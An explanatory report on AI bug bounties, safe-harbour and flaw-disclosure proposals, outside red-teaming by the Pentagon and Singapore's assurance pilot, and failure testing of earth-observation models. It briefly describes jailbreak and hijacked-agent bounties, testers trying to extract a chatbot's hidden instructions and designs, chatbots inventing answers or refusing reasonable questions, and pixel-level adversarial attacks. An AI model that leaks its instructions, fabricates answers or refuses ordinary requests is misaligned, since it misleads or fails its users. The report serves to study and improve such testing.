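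Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, such as the Gemini app. Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope on their own. By then Google had paid over $430,000 for vulnerabilities related to its AI products. That is small compared with the record $17.1 million that, according to SecurityWeek, Google paid in bounties in 2025.

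A second kind of bounty tests safeguards against misuse. Testers try to get the model to help with something it should refuse, such as making a biological weapon. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty but periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In 2025, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden questions. Companies have good reason to keep this work private, since a successful entry is also a set of instructions for misuse. But as a result, outsiders learn little about who tried, for how long and with what success, which they would need to know to judge the safeguards.

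Bias bounties are the oldest kind of AI bounty to deal purely with a model's behaviour. In 2021 Twitter held a contest to find harms in the algorithm that cropped images for its users' feeds. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the algorithm favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. Queer in AI, a group for LGBTQ+ people in the field, later ran a bounty for biases that affect its community. When a contest has fixed prizes, the organisers don't have to put a price on each bias, a problem that the 2020 proposal for AI bounties left open. But a contest ends when the judges announce the winners, so people don't get a permanent place to send complaints.

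OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty falls somewhere between these kinds. It pays for reports of hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. Quinn, a technology journalist, reports a maximum payment of $7,500.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2026 rates | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
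| Anthropic safeguards, 2025 | A universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| Google AI, October 2025 | Attacks that alter accounts, leak data or disrupt service | $20,000 |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Hijacked agents and other abuse or safety risks | $7,500 |
| Twitter bias contest, 2021 | Evidence of harm from image cropping | $3,500 |

At OpenAI, the top base reward for a security vulnerability is about 13 times the top reward for a safety flaw, which gives skilled testers a strong reason to look for security vulnerabilities instead. When Google raised some rewards in 2024, its established testers shifted towards the work that paid more, and AI testers would probably do the same.

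### The case for a wider system

Most of these programmes leave out people who find a flaw that nobody has offered to pay for. Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers and practitioners, argued in March 2024 that such people also risked losing their accounts, because the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of what testers have to do, such as bypassing safeguards. The group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

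Several companies already offered a safe harbour, but it typically covered only traditional security research. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, which left little protection for testers whose findings might embarrass the company.

The group asked for commitments to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would cover research on all flaws, including outputs that the usage policy forbids, and the company would not be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would either avoid suspending researchers' accounts or reinstate them after a fair appeal.

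The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher testing a safeguard looks much like a criminal doing so. The group suggested that universities or non-profit bodies vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The group acknowledged that a company could still choose only friendly institutions, and proposed an open appeals process for suspended accounts as an alternative. Neither promise would protect a tester from prosecution. Some countries make it a crime to generate certain images for any reason, and only governments can change those laws.

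The evidence for this comes largely from the group's own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They note that their sample omits researchers who were too worried to start testing, so they can't tell how much testing the companies' terms prevented. But the terms were public, so anyone could read what they prohibited.

A company that protects researchers from reprisals can still deny that a flaw exists. Cattell and colleagues proposed a process to address this, called coordinated flaw disclosure. It starts with the model card, a document describing the model. In it, the developer would state the system's intent, preferably with measurable claims, and its scope, including known problems the developer doesn't plan to fix within a year. A flaw is then unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope, so the definition depends on the product. An image generator advertised as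 free of demographic bias would have a flaw if it drew nearly all doctors as men, while the same pictures from an experimental model with no such claim might not count as one.

A reporter would submit sample inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the card. If the company rejected the report, for instance because the samples were unrepresentative, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. To settle the dispute, the panel could ask for confidential data without making it public. Once the company accepted a flaw, an automated system would store the samples and rerun them on later versions of the model to catch flaws that return after retraining.

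The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card and could avoid most reports by promising very little. The paper notes that Mistral's sparse card for a base model would be inadequate for this process. The proposed remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose within scope once enough people use the model for it, whether or not the developer listed it. If thousands of people used a general chatbot to check their medication, for example, dangerous errors about doses would become reportable. Someone would still have to set the threshold and count the users, and usually only the company has the figures.

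### Objections and what companies adopted

OpenAI excluded model safety issues when it opened its first bug bounty in 2023, saying they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). It asked people to report them through a separate form, without payment. Google similarly said in 2025 that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with a model's content. It said users should report these through the feedback tools in its products, which also record details such as the model used.

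Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a similar exclusion.

These are reasonable objections to paying for every bad answer, which would encourage people to type prompts all day and send in the results. They are weaker against a reporting system because, as the 2020 proposal pointed out, users can benefit from a report even without a fix. A feedback button gives the company the same information, but the person who presses it generally can't appeal, and other users don't find out.

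The companies have loosened their rules somewhat since 2023. After seeing an early draft of the safe-harbour proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the limits of the protection unclear. OpenAI's 2026 safety programme pays for reports of several kinds of behaviour that the 2023 rules would have excluded. It may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation condition essentially makes the 2023 objection a requirement for payment, so a bias that only retraining could reduce would probably not qualify.

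The company also makes the decision. OpenAI's own teams triage the reports, and at Google a single reward panel reviews the payments. Neither company uses the kind of independent panel that Cattell and colleagues envisioned.

### Reports written by AI

AI has made bug reports much easier to write. In May 2026 GitHub described a sharp increase in submissions that showed no real security impact, including purely theoretical attacks and problems its rules already excluded. Some other programmes had shut down. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, stopped taking new reports in 2026 because of an influx of AI-assisted research.

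Google followed on 1 October, when it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source software. It still takes reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems used to build and distribute the code. The programme, launched in August 2022, covers projects such as the Go programming language and pays between $100 and $31,337, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. It promised an update in early 2027. Google had warned in March about invented bugs in AI-generated reports, but also praised AI that year for finding real ones, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

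A company may close a bug bounty programme that still receives good reports because reviewing the invalid ones takes too much time. Suppose a company gets 1,000 reports a year, spends half an hour on each and finds 50 that are valid. It spends 500 hours, or 10 hours per valid report. If the number of reports rises to 4,000 and the same 50 are valid, it spends 2,000 hours, or 40 hours per valid report. The time spent per valid report is the time per report divided by the share that are valid. At Hack the Pentagon, where 12 per cent of reports were valid and new, spending half an hour on each report would have come to about four hours per useful report.

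If reviewers cost $100 an hour, also an invented figure, the reviewing cost per valid report rises from $1,000 to $4,000. GitHub's public programme pays $2,000 for a medium-severity vulnerability, so a company paying the same reward would then spend twice as much on reviewing as on the reward.

The response that takes the least work is to reject weak reports sooner. Suppose the company spends three minutes on each of the 4,000 reports, rejects those without a working demonstration and gives the remaining 800 the full half-hour. The total is 200 + 400 = 600 hours, or 12 hours per valid report if all 50 pass the first check. If the check wrongly rejects 10 of them, the company spends 15 hours per valid report it accepts, and 10 real vulnerabilities remain unfixed.

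GitHub's bug bounty program now requires a working demonstration of the attack and treats reports that only describe what an attacker might do as incomplete. It allows AI tools as long as the person checks the result before sending it. For minor findings that lead to a fix but pose little risk, GitHub gives merchandise instead of money, much as Netscape did for lesser bugs in 1995.

In July GitHub also split its programme into a public part and an invitation-only part. Anyone can enter the public part, but people without a sufficient record on HackerOne, the platform GitHub uses, can send at most four reports while they establish one. Testers earn a place in the invitation-only part with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. The following rates apply to reports made since 27 July 2026.

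| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

OpenAI's November changes also raise pay, for good evidence and for loyal testers. Both companies hope that higher pay will bring better reports from the best people. Google did receive better reports after its 2024 increase, which gives this idea some support.

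These filters suit security vulnerabilities better than other flaws, because a skilled person can demonstrate a vulnerability and may find similar ones elsewhere. Someone who notices that a model gives worse answers in her dialect may only ever make one report. She has no record on HackerOne and can't produce a working attack, because the flaw doesn't involve one. Her evidence would be a set of comparisons, which takes longer to check than an exploit and is easy to fabricate with an AI tool. A company that wanted such reports would need reviewers who could rerun the comparisons.

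## Which organisations outside AI labs have adopted these practices?

AI companies publish the rules of their bounty programmes and some results of their red-team exercises. Hospitals, banks and government departments that use AI publish much less, so nobody knows exactly how many have adopted these practices. Many organisations now know the standards, but the best-documented outside testing has taken place in pilots organised by governments.

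### Surveys and certificates

The broadest figures come from a survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of the organisations surveyed, 36 per cent named ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, as a regulatory influence, 33 per cent named NIST's risk framework, and 60 per cent named the EU's data protection law. The consultancy McKinsey probably ran the survey, since IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes the index's figures on governance jobs to a McKinsey survey. A standard can influence organisations that are not certified to it, so the share with a certificate is presumably much smaller.

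Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are harder to count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of ISO's worldwide figures, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI applications, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

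The figures for certifiers are better. *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (Gunji, 2026), an overview of Japan's conformity assessment scheme, lists how many certifiers each national accreditation body had approved for ISO/IEC 42001 as of March 2026. The total is 47, though a certifier approved in two countries would be counted twice. Three American bodies had approved 23, Turkey's seven and South Korea's six. Britain's was still running a pilot begun in September 2024.

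ISMS-AC (2026), the Japanese accreditation body where Gunji works, approved its first two certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026. By the end of that March, its certifiers for ISO/IEC 27001 had 8,470 certified organisations. But the older scheme had only 144 at the end of its first year, 2002, and didn't pass 1,000 until its fourth year, so a slow start for the AI standard is weak evidence of how widely it will eventually be adopted. ISMS-AC lists meeting tender conditions as one benefit of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. If buyers began to ask for the AI certificate too, suppliers would have a much stronger reason to get one.

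So far the certificate seems to appeal mainly to suppliers. Gunji names 13 holders as examples, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Samsung SDS and Infosys. Most sell technology, and none is a hospital or a bank. *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介* (Fushida, 2026), a case study by a manager at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, reports that the company obtained its certificate in November 2025 as an AI provider, for developing and supplying a single product. Customers using the company's other products can't rely on that certificate.

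Organisations that only use AI can also follow ISO/IEC 42001. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company, did so for an AI assistant used by its staff. The company already had management systems for information security, quality, and health and safety. It compared their requirements with the standard's and extended existing procedures where it could. Companies may also have a legal motive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company facing a negligence claim can offer a certified management system as evidence of due care, even though the certificate doesn't attest that any particular AI system is safe.

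There appears to be no official or academic count of how many organisations that deploy AI use red-teaming. The closest figure is in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a testing pilot in Singapore, where testers used adversarial red-teaming on 7 of 17 applications (41 per cent). Even if the 17 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 18 to 67 per cent. But the organisations behind them had volunteered, and five were suppliers whose business customers would use the application. The share among all deployers is probably a good deal lower.

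### Military medicine and the bias bounties

The US Defense Department had years of experience inviting outsiders to attack its websites when it began testing AI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had inherited the bug bounties that began with Hack the Pentagon in 2016, and had moved from short contests to a bounty that stays open for a year.

In January 2025 the office announced the results of a red-teaming exercise on AI for military medicine. It had worked with the Defense Health Agency and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) describes the design. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services. They tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes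 and answering medical questions. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants' opinions of a brand wouldn't affect the results. Participants made up their cases to protect patients' privacy.

The exercise produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, about four per participant. Some concerned bias related to patients' demographics. The department would not give further details or name the models, so another hospital could copy the method but would learn almost nothing about which model to avoid. The department also didn't say how many conversations the participants had, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. They also don't know how many of the potential problems proved to be real.

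The department itself may gain more from the exercise. It planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook so that its other branches could run similar exercises. If the department put either use into service and that use fell under a White House memorandum on AI in national security, it would have to follow the memorandum's risk-management practices. Officials who expect to face such a requirement have some reason to look for problems early.

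A year before, the office had paid members of the public to look for bias. In July 2023 it asked for companies to help run the programme, as Edwards (2023) reported in *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program*. The first of two planned bounties ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran it and scored the entries. In its announcement, reprinted by MilitarySpot as *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty*, the department invited people with no coding experience and said it would fund the rewards.

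This bounty avoided two weaknesses of the AI companies' own programmes. People with no track record as hackers could be paid for finding biased behaviour, and the judges didn't work for the model's developer. But the first round covered open-source chatbots, which the department didn't necessarily control, and the announcement said only that it "may consider" the results in later research and policy. A participant could therefore earn a reward for proving that a chatbot was biased without the finding leading to any change.

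Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complained that the US Department of Defense had halved its operational testing office. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she took the cut as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, without the rigorous checks it had used since the 1980s.

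### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began pairing organisations that had generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. By May it had brought together 17 organisations and 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The organisations included an airport, a hospital, several banks and a manufacturer. The rules required a firm that had neither built nor deployed the application to test all of it, not just the language model inside it. Checks of paperwork did not qualify. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them for a limited group of users.

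PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI both tested Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers. PRISM Eval used an automated tool to try thousands of times to get harmful content out of it. Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers to see whether the chatbot invented answers or refused reasonable questions. Internal tools have also been red-teamed. The testing firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot give away confidential designs and its own hidden instructions, as a disloyal employee might.

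Many participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests. Published lists of AI risks are long, and most organisations had not automated this kind of work before, so they had little experience of what could go wrong. Some teams started from a full list of risks and narrowed it down, which made their choices easier to justify to a regulator. Others first asked what would do the most harm to their users or business, which was quicker.

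They then had to choose a measure, and familiar names could be misleading. "Faithfulness", for example, can mean that the source documents support everything in the AI's answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If a chatbot tells a traveller that a lounge has showers, and the airport's documents don't mention showers, the answer is faithful only in the second sense.

Getting suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Few teams had enough old records, and those records often needed anonymising or new labels from an expert. Planning also took so much of the schedule that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, too few to catch rare failures reliably.

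Catching a failure that happens 0.01 per cent of the time, with 99.99 per cent confidence, takes about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI estimates about 10,000, but that many would have only a 63 per cent chance of triggering the failure (1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>). Two of the pilot's testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, but they were exceptions.

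The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test working applications in a few weeks, typically with 50 to 100 hours of staff time. It is not evidence that the applications were safe, because the foundation didn't ask to see any test results, and nobody outside each pair knows how many failures the testers found or whether anyone fixed them.

This privacy probably helped with recruitment, and the AI Verify Foundation kept it when it replaced the pilot with a permanent "sandbox" in July 2025. Under the terms in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), regulators may observe a test, but participants can decline. Participants publish their methods and difficulties but not their results, and they don't receive a certificate. The foundation was also working on a subsidy to cover part of the testers' fees.

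AI Verify Foundation had counted 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total apparently includes the pilot, which had 17, since the latest group had 13. Thirteen applications in about a year is slow growth for a scheme that finds testers for its participants. But three of the original participants, Changi General Hospital and the technology companies NCS and Fourtitude, returned for another round with a different tester, which suggests they found the first round at least somewhat useful.

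AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that participants asked for common testing standards and a way to tell good testers from bad ones, and that some complained about the cost. Singapore's government partly addressed these concerns on 18 May 2026 by announcing a programme to accredit testing firms. The US geospatial agency's pilot, by contrast, accredits models.

### A hospital and a bank

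Two of the Singapore cases are documented in enough detail to compare. *Medical Report Summarisation* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) covers Changi General Hospital, and *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) covers Standard Chartered, an international bank.

| | Changi General Hospital | Standard Chartered |
|---|---|---|
| **What the AI does** | Summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up | Drafts emails from the bank's staff to wealthy clients |
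| **Tester** | SoftServe, an IT consultancy | PwC, an accounting and consulting firm |
| **Test data** | About 100 anonymised reports from real patients | Invented clients, starting with 20 profiles |
| **Yardstick** | Experts' labels and US clinical guidelines | The client data and the tool's own instructions |
| **Staff time, both sides** | About 30 hours | About 620 hours |

The hospital's AI extracts eight facts from each patient's reports, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest. It then recommends a follow-up in line with the guidelines. SoftServe wrote the guidelines as a program so it could check the facts and the recommendation separately. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though one of the facts was wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, and the same mistake in another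 patient could lead to the wrong follow-up.

The testers thought 100 reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones and suggested that 1,000 might be needed. By the rule used for clean red-team results, a test without errors would put the error rate below about 3 per cent with 100 reports and 0.3 per cent with 1,000. But a busy specialist has to label each additional report. The reference used for comparison was also incomplete, because SoftServe's program left out some unusual cases.

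This test was not a red-team exercise, because nobody tried to trick the AI. The pilot's other main health case, an assistant from Singapore's health technology agency Synapxe, involved advice to the public. Its tester concluded that a fixed set of questions can't capture how people use such an application (AI Verify Foundation, *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025).

At Standard Chartered, another AI model checked the emails, and human experts rechecked some of its verdicts. The model looked for statements that contradicted the client's data or had no basis in it. It also checked the emails against a list of requirements, including a ban on language that promises returns. PwC took this list from the instructions the bank had given its email tool, so the test could show that the tool failed to follow its instructions, but not that the instructions had left out something important. Another test compared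 several drafts written for the same client and gave high marks if they were similar, so drafts that all repeated the same mistake would also score well.

The bank couldn't easily use real clients' data, and its staff needed specialist knowledge to invent realistic substitutes. Legal and risk reviews also took considerable time before testing could start. PwC spent about 520 hours on the work and the bank about 100, while running the AI models cost a few hundred US dollars. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the staff time would cost $62,000, so cheaper computing would hardly reduce the total.

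### What favoured adoption

None of these organisations appears to have acted because a law required it to test AI. Each already had rules or habits that it could extend to AI. The Pentagon had bounties, the hospital clinical guidelines, the bank compliance rules and TVS management systems. These gave them a starting point for deciding what counts as a failure. An organisation automating a task with no written standard for good work would find this harder.

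They also had access to people who could recognise a failure. The military exercise drew on more than 200 volunteers with medical or analytical experience, most of whom an outside company would have struggled to recruit. Even so, the hospital and the bank ran short of experts' time. It was probably easier to justify taking those experts away from their usual work because staff already understood the possible harm, such as a missed follow-up or an improper promise to a client.

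Public bodies supported the testing in the American and Singaporean cases. The Defense Department paid for its bounties, and the AI Verify Foundation found testers for organisations that might not have known where to look. It is unclear how much testing would continue without this support. Testing also went ahead in all the published cases. Other organisations may have had the same rules, experts and support and still decided against testing, so these conditions may help but not be enough.

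Finally, the participants could keep embarrassing results private. The Pentagon withheld its findings, and in Singapore only the deployer and the tester saw the results. Fewer organisations would probably have volunteered if they'd had to publish, but the patients and bank clients who depend on these systems can't find out how well the systems performed.

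## How does AI for earth observation fail, and what has adversarial testing found?

Earth observation researchers publish more about how their AI systems fail than hospitals and banks do, partly because they work with open satellite images and can share their code. Most of the failures they describe involve no attacker, and occur either because a model processes images unlike its training data or because a flawed test overstates its performance.

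### New regions, seasons and sensors

A model that maps crops learns what fields looked like in certain places on certain dates. In April a field may be green in southern Spain and still bare in Finland, so a model trained on Spanish images could mistake Finnish farmland for fallow land. This difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called distribution shift, and a changing climate can cause it too. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a weather model trained on past records may do badly if extreme events become more common.

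BigEarthNet, a model trained on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images, reaches 85 per cent accuracy or more in the best case but drops to 20 per cent in the worst, according to an article by Peter Baumann presented in *Model Fencing* (Van Rees, 2026). Baumann is chief executive of rasdaman, which makes software for querying satellite archives. He doesn't explain what the worst case was, and his company is building a product to prevent such failures, so the lower figure can't be taken as typical performance.

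An overall score can hide this kind of failure. Ghamisi and colleagues suggest checking whether a building detector works equally well in rich and poor neighbourhoods. In an invented example, a detector finds 90 per cent of buildings in planned districts and 40 per cent in informal settlements. If only 5 per cent of the test buildings are in informal settlements, the overall rate is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5 per cent. An aid agency relying on that score could plan a vaccination campaign with a map that misses most homes in the settlements.

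Differences in sensors and viewing conditions are easier to study because researchers can simulate them. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) degraded high-resolution optical images in 12 ways, including haze, motion blur, compression and missing strips of data, each at five levels of severity. It then measured how much worse geospatial foundation models performed on six tasks. One task was to name the kind of scene in an image, such as a beach or a port.

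| Model | Correct on clean images | Average over all 12 kinds of damage | With motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP (large version) | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| SatMAE++ | 91% | 68% | 29% |
| LHRS-Bot | 88% | 83% | 68% |
| RVSA | 85% | 55% | 23% |

SatMAE++ did slightly better than LHRS-Bot on clean images, but in haze it scored 63 per cent and LHRS-Bot scored 88 per cent. A buyer in a hazy region who compared only the clean scores would choose the wrong model.

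Li and colleagues think the difference comes from training. SatMAE++ and RVSA learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, which probably makes them sensitive to fine detail. The other two learned to match images with text, which depends more on the scene as a whole. But the reconstruction models did better at labeling every pixel in images of a city, even when the images were damaged, so neither kind is more reliable for every purpose.

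The averages give equal weight to each kind of damage, but a real satellite's images may show haze every week and rarely show motion blur. Li and colleagues also left out radar, so their results don't show how well the Copernicus flood map would perform on damaged images.

### Models used outside their domain

Baumann's clearest example is a crop classifier from Wageningen Research that worked well on Dutch farmland but also classified open water as crops. A specialist would have masked out the water first. In a long automated workflow, perhaps nobody would notice the error, and the nonexistent crops could be counted in a harvest estimate.

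To prevent this, Baumann's company and Constructor University in Bremen propose "model fencing", in which the server would run a model only where the results are likely to be reliable. The first version checks technical requirements, such as whether an image comes from the right satellite and includes the right wavelengths. This stops people from feeding Landsat images to a model made for Sentinel-2. It would not have stopped the mistake over water, because the water pixels came from the same satellite and covered the same wavelengths as the field pixels. A planned second phase would add rules about land cover and season.

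Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, recommend a more general method. For each place on a map, software measures how far the model's inputs, such as climate and reflected light, differ from those in the training data. Where the difference is too large, the map shows grey instead of a prediction. The remaining places make up the model's "area of applicability". On a crop map, open water would probably be grey, because it reflects light so differently from a field. The method can't detect places where the inputs resemble the training data but the correct prediction is different. If two crops look alike from space and farmers in the training region grow only one of them, the model will confidently mislabel the other crop elsewhere.

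Grey areas might cover much of a global map. Meyer and Pebesma note that field measurements are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within those regions around heavily studied sites. They also describe how errors spread from one map to the next when researchers treat predictions as measurements at each step. Researchers mapping soil worms and the potential for new forests used global soil maps as an input, and those soil maps had been made using modelled climate maps.

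### How a random test inflates the score

Spatial autocorrelation can make a weak model look strong. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They combined records of 11.8 million trees from more than 190,000 inventory plots in five central African countries into about 60,000 squares, each one kilometre across. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a square's biomass from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables.

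They then tested the model in two ways. For the random split, they randomly divided the squares into 10 groups, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. For the geographic split, they divided the squares into 44 clusters by location and held back one cluster at a time for testing.

| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
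|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic split | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model: guess the average everywhere | – | 82 |

R² is roughly the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores about 0. The model's typical error was 31 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average in the random test (1 − 56.5/82), but only 5 per cent smaller in the geographic test.

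The random test was easy because forests up to about 120 kilometres apart tended to have similar biomass, and nearly every test square had training squares close by. To measure the effect of distance, Ploton and colleagues tested the model on single squares after removing all training data within a set radius. When they removed no nearby data, R² was about 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres and to almost nothing beyond 100.

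Ploton and colleagues also trained a model on only each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the model with 36 variables. Those variables identified a square's position to within about 25 kilometres. The first model was therefore mostly inferring a square's location and predicting the same biomass as its neighbours, which doesn't work in a forest that nobody has surveyed. Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon both came with good scores, yet they show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues blame this kind of testing for the discrepancy.

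### Why geographic splits can mislead too

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that holding back whole areas creates the opposite error, making the map look less accurate than it is. Users want to know the map's average accuracy, and many places on a map have training data nearby, but this method tests only places far from training data.

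They checked this in a simulation that treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, about 930 by 1,640 kilometres, as the truth. They drew 500 training points from the map, built a model, and compared the error that each testing method reported with the model's actual error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points.

When the training points were spread across the area, the random split gave a nearly correct estimate of the map's accuracy, and both geographic methods underestimated it. When the points were clustered, the random split overestimated accuracy but was still closer to the truth than the geographic methods. The only method that was reliable throughout was testing the map at new locations chosen at random from the whole area. Such a sample doesn't need to avoid the training points, because it includes places near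 them and far from them in the same proportions as the map.

This reply doesn't justify the score of 0.53, because Ploton and colleagues' plots were in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random splits too optimistic in that situation. But the map's accuracy isn't necessarily 0.14 either, because it depends on how much of the map is near plots. Suppose the typical error is 56.5 tonnes near the plots and 82 tonnes, no better than guessing, beyond 100 kilometres. The overall error is the square root of the average squared error, weighted by area. If 80 per cent of a map is near plots and the rest is beyond 100 kilometres, that is √(0.8 × 56.5² + 0.2 × 82²), or about 62 tonnes. If only 30 per cent is near plots, it is about 75 tonnes. The same model can therefore produce a fairly good map of one country and a nearly useless map of another.

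In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation with more patterns of training points and found that each side was right in some cases. They propose measuring how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then grouping the training data so that the held-back points are at similar distances from the rest. This gave reliable estimates for both scattered and clustered points. Linnenbrink had helped develop the technique, but the code for the comparison is public.

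The technique also overestimated accuracy when the model had to predict an entirely new region. No way of dividing the existing data can show how a model performs in conditions absent from the data. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy only for the area of applicability, and they agree with Wadoux and colleagues that a random sample of the whole map is best.

Such samples are rare because someone has to visit each place to collect them. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* shows that they are hard to get even on a well-studied continent. National forest inventories would help to validate the maps, but their methods differ between countries and most of the data are restricted. The mapmakers had field data on timber volume from four sites, in Catalonia, Romania and two parts of Finland, and no measurements to check their maps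 of below-ground biomass.

### Altered pixels

An attacker can make a model fail by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error, whereas the attacker calculates how to adjust each pixel to increase the error, repeating the step several times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reviews a decade in which researchers found this weakness in many models. In one example, a classifier for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelengths, classified only 35 per cent of pixels correctly after the attack.

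In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two images of the same place and report what changed, for example from forest to buildings. They tested the models on four datasets and changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The models' average F-scores fell from between 62 and 76 out of 100 to between 8 and 11. The F-score combines the share of real changes that a model finds with the share of its reported changes that are real.

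Random noise within the same limit reduced the scores by at most 0.05 per cent, and shifting the images by up to a pixel reduced them by 1 to 3 per cent. A model that passes a test with ordinary noise can therefore still fail badly under a deliberate attack.

The attacked models still detected many of the places that had changed, but usually misidentified the kind of change. An analyst who checked only the locations might not suspect anything. Altering just one of the two images reduced the scores by 53 to 73 per cent, so a trustworthy older image gives limited protection if someone has tampered with the new one.

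These results assume that the attacker has a copy of the model. When Yu and colleagues used images prepared against one model to attack another, the average reduction was 4.4 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the original target. The paper calls these reductions "attack success rates", but they are not the share of attempts that succeeded. The largest reduction, 27 per cent, was between two models built on the same image encoder, the part that turns pixels into features. Products adapted from the same foundation model may also share an encoder.

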